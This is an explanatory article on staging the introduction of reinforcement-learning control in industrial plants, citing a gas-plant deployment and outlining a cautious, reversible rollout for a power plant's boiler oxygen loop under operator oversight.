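Aramco, the Saudi oil company, and the control supplier Yokogawa took a similar approach at the Fadhili gas-processing plant. Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco’s Fadhili gas plant* describes how engineers trained reinforcement-learning software on a detailed simulator and tested it against a wide range of disturbances. They then introduced it section by section in the unit that removes acid gases, leaving the existing safety interlocks in place. Preliminary results showed a 10 to 15 percent reduction in steam and chemical solvent use, about 5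 percent less electricity use, and far fewer manual interventions.

In a power plant, boiler oxygen would be a sensible first loop. The move could go like this:

1. **Silent running.** For a month, the AI calculates settings that nobody sees, and engineers compare them with what the operators did.
2. **Advisory mode.** Operators approve each change for long enough to cover hot and cold weather, and record why they reject any.
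3. **Supervised automatic mode.** The AI adjusts oxygen within narrow limits on day shifts, while an engineer watches.
4. **Normal automatic mode.** The AI runs on all shifts, with the fallback rule in force and regular periods switched off for comparison.

The first loop should be the one where a mistake would do the least harm, even if another would save more money. Plant staff should set the conditions for each step in advance, such as no harmful proposals in the simulation and prediction errors within their usual range. Otherwise the date of the next step will tend to depend on the project's budget.

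Engineers need to test each newly automated loop together with the ones already automated. Changing the oxygen affects the steam temperature, so two AI-controlled loops that each work well alone can keep reacting to each other's corrections. Ten loops have 45 possible pairs, though engineers can skip pairs with no physical connection.

The move to automatic control also has to be reversible. If the vendor retrains the model or the plant rebuilds the burners, the loop should go back to advisory mode until operators and engineers have checked the AI's predictions again.
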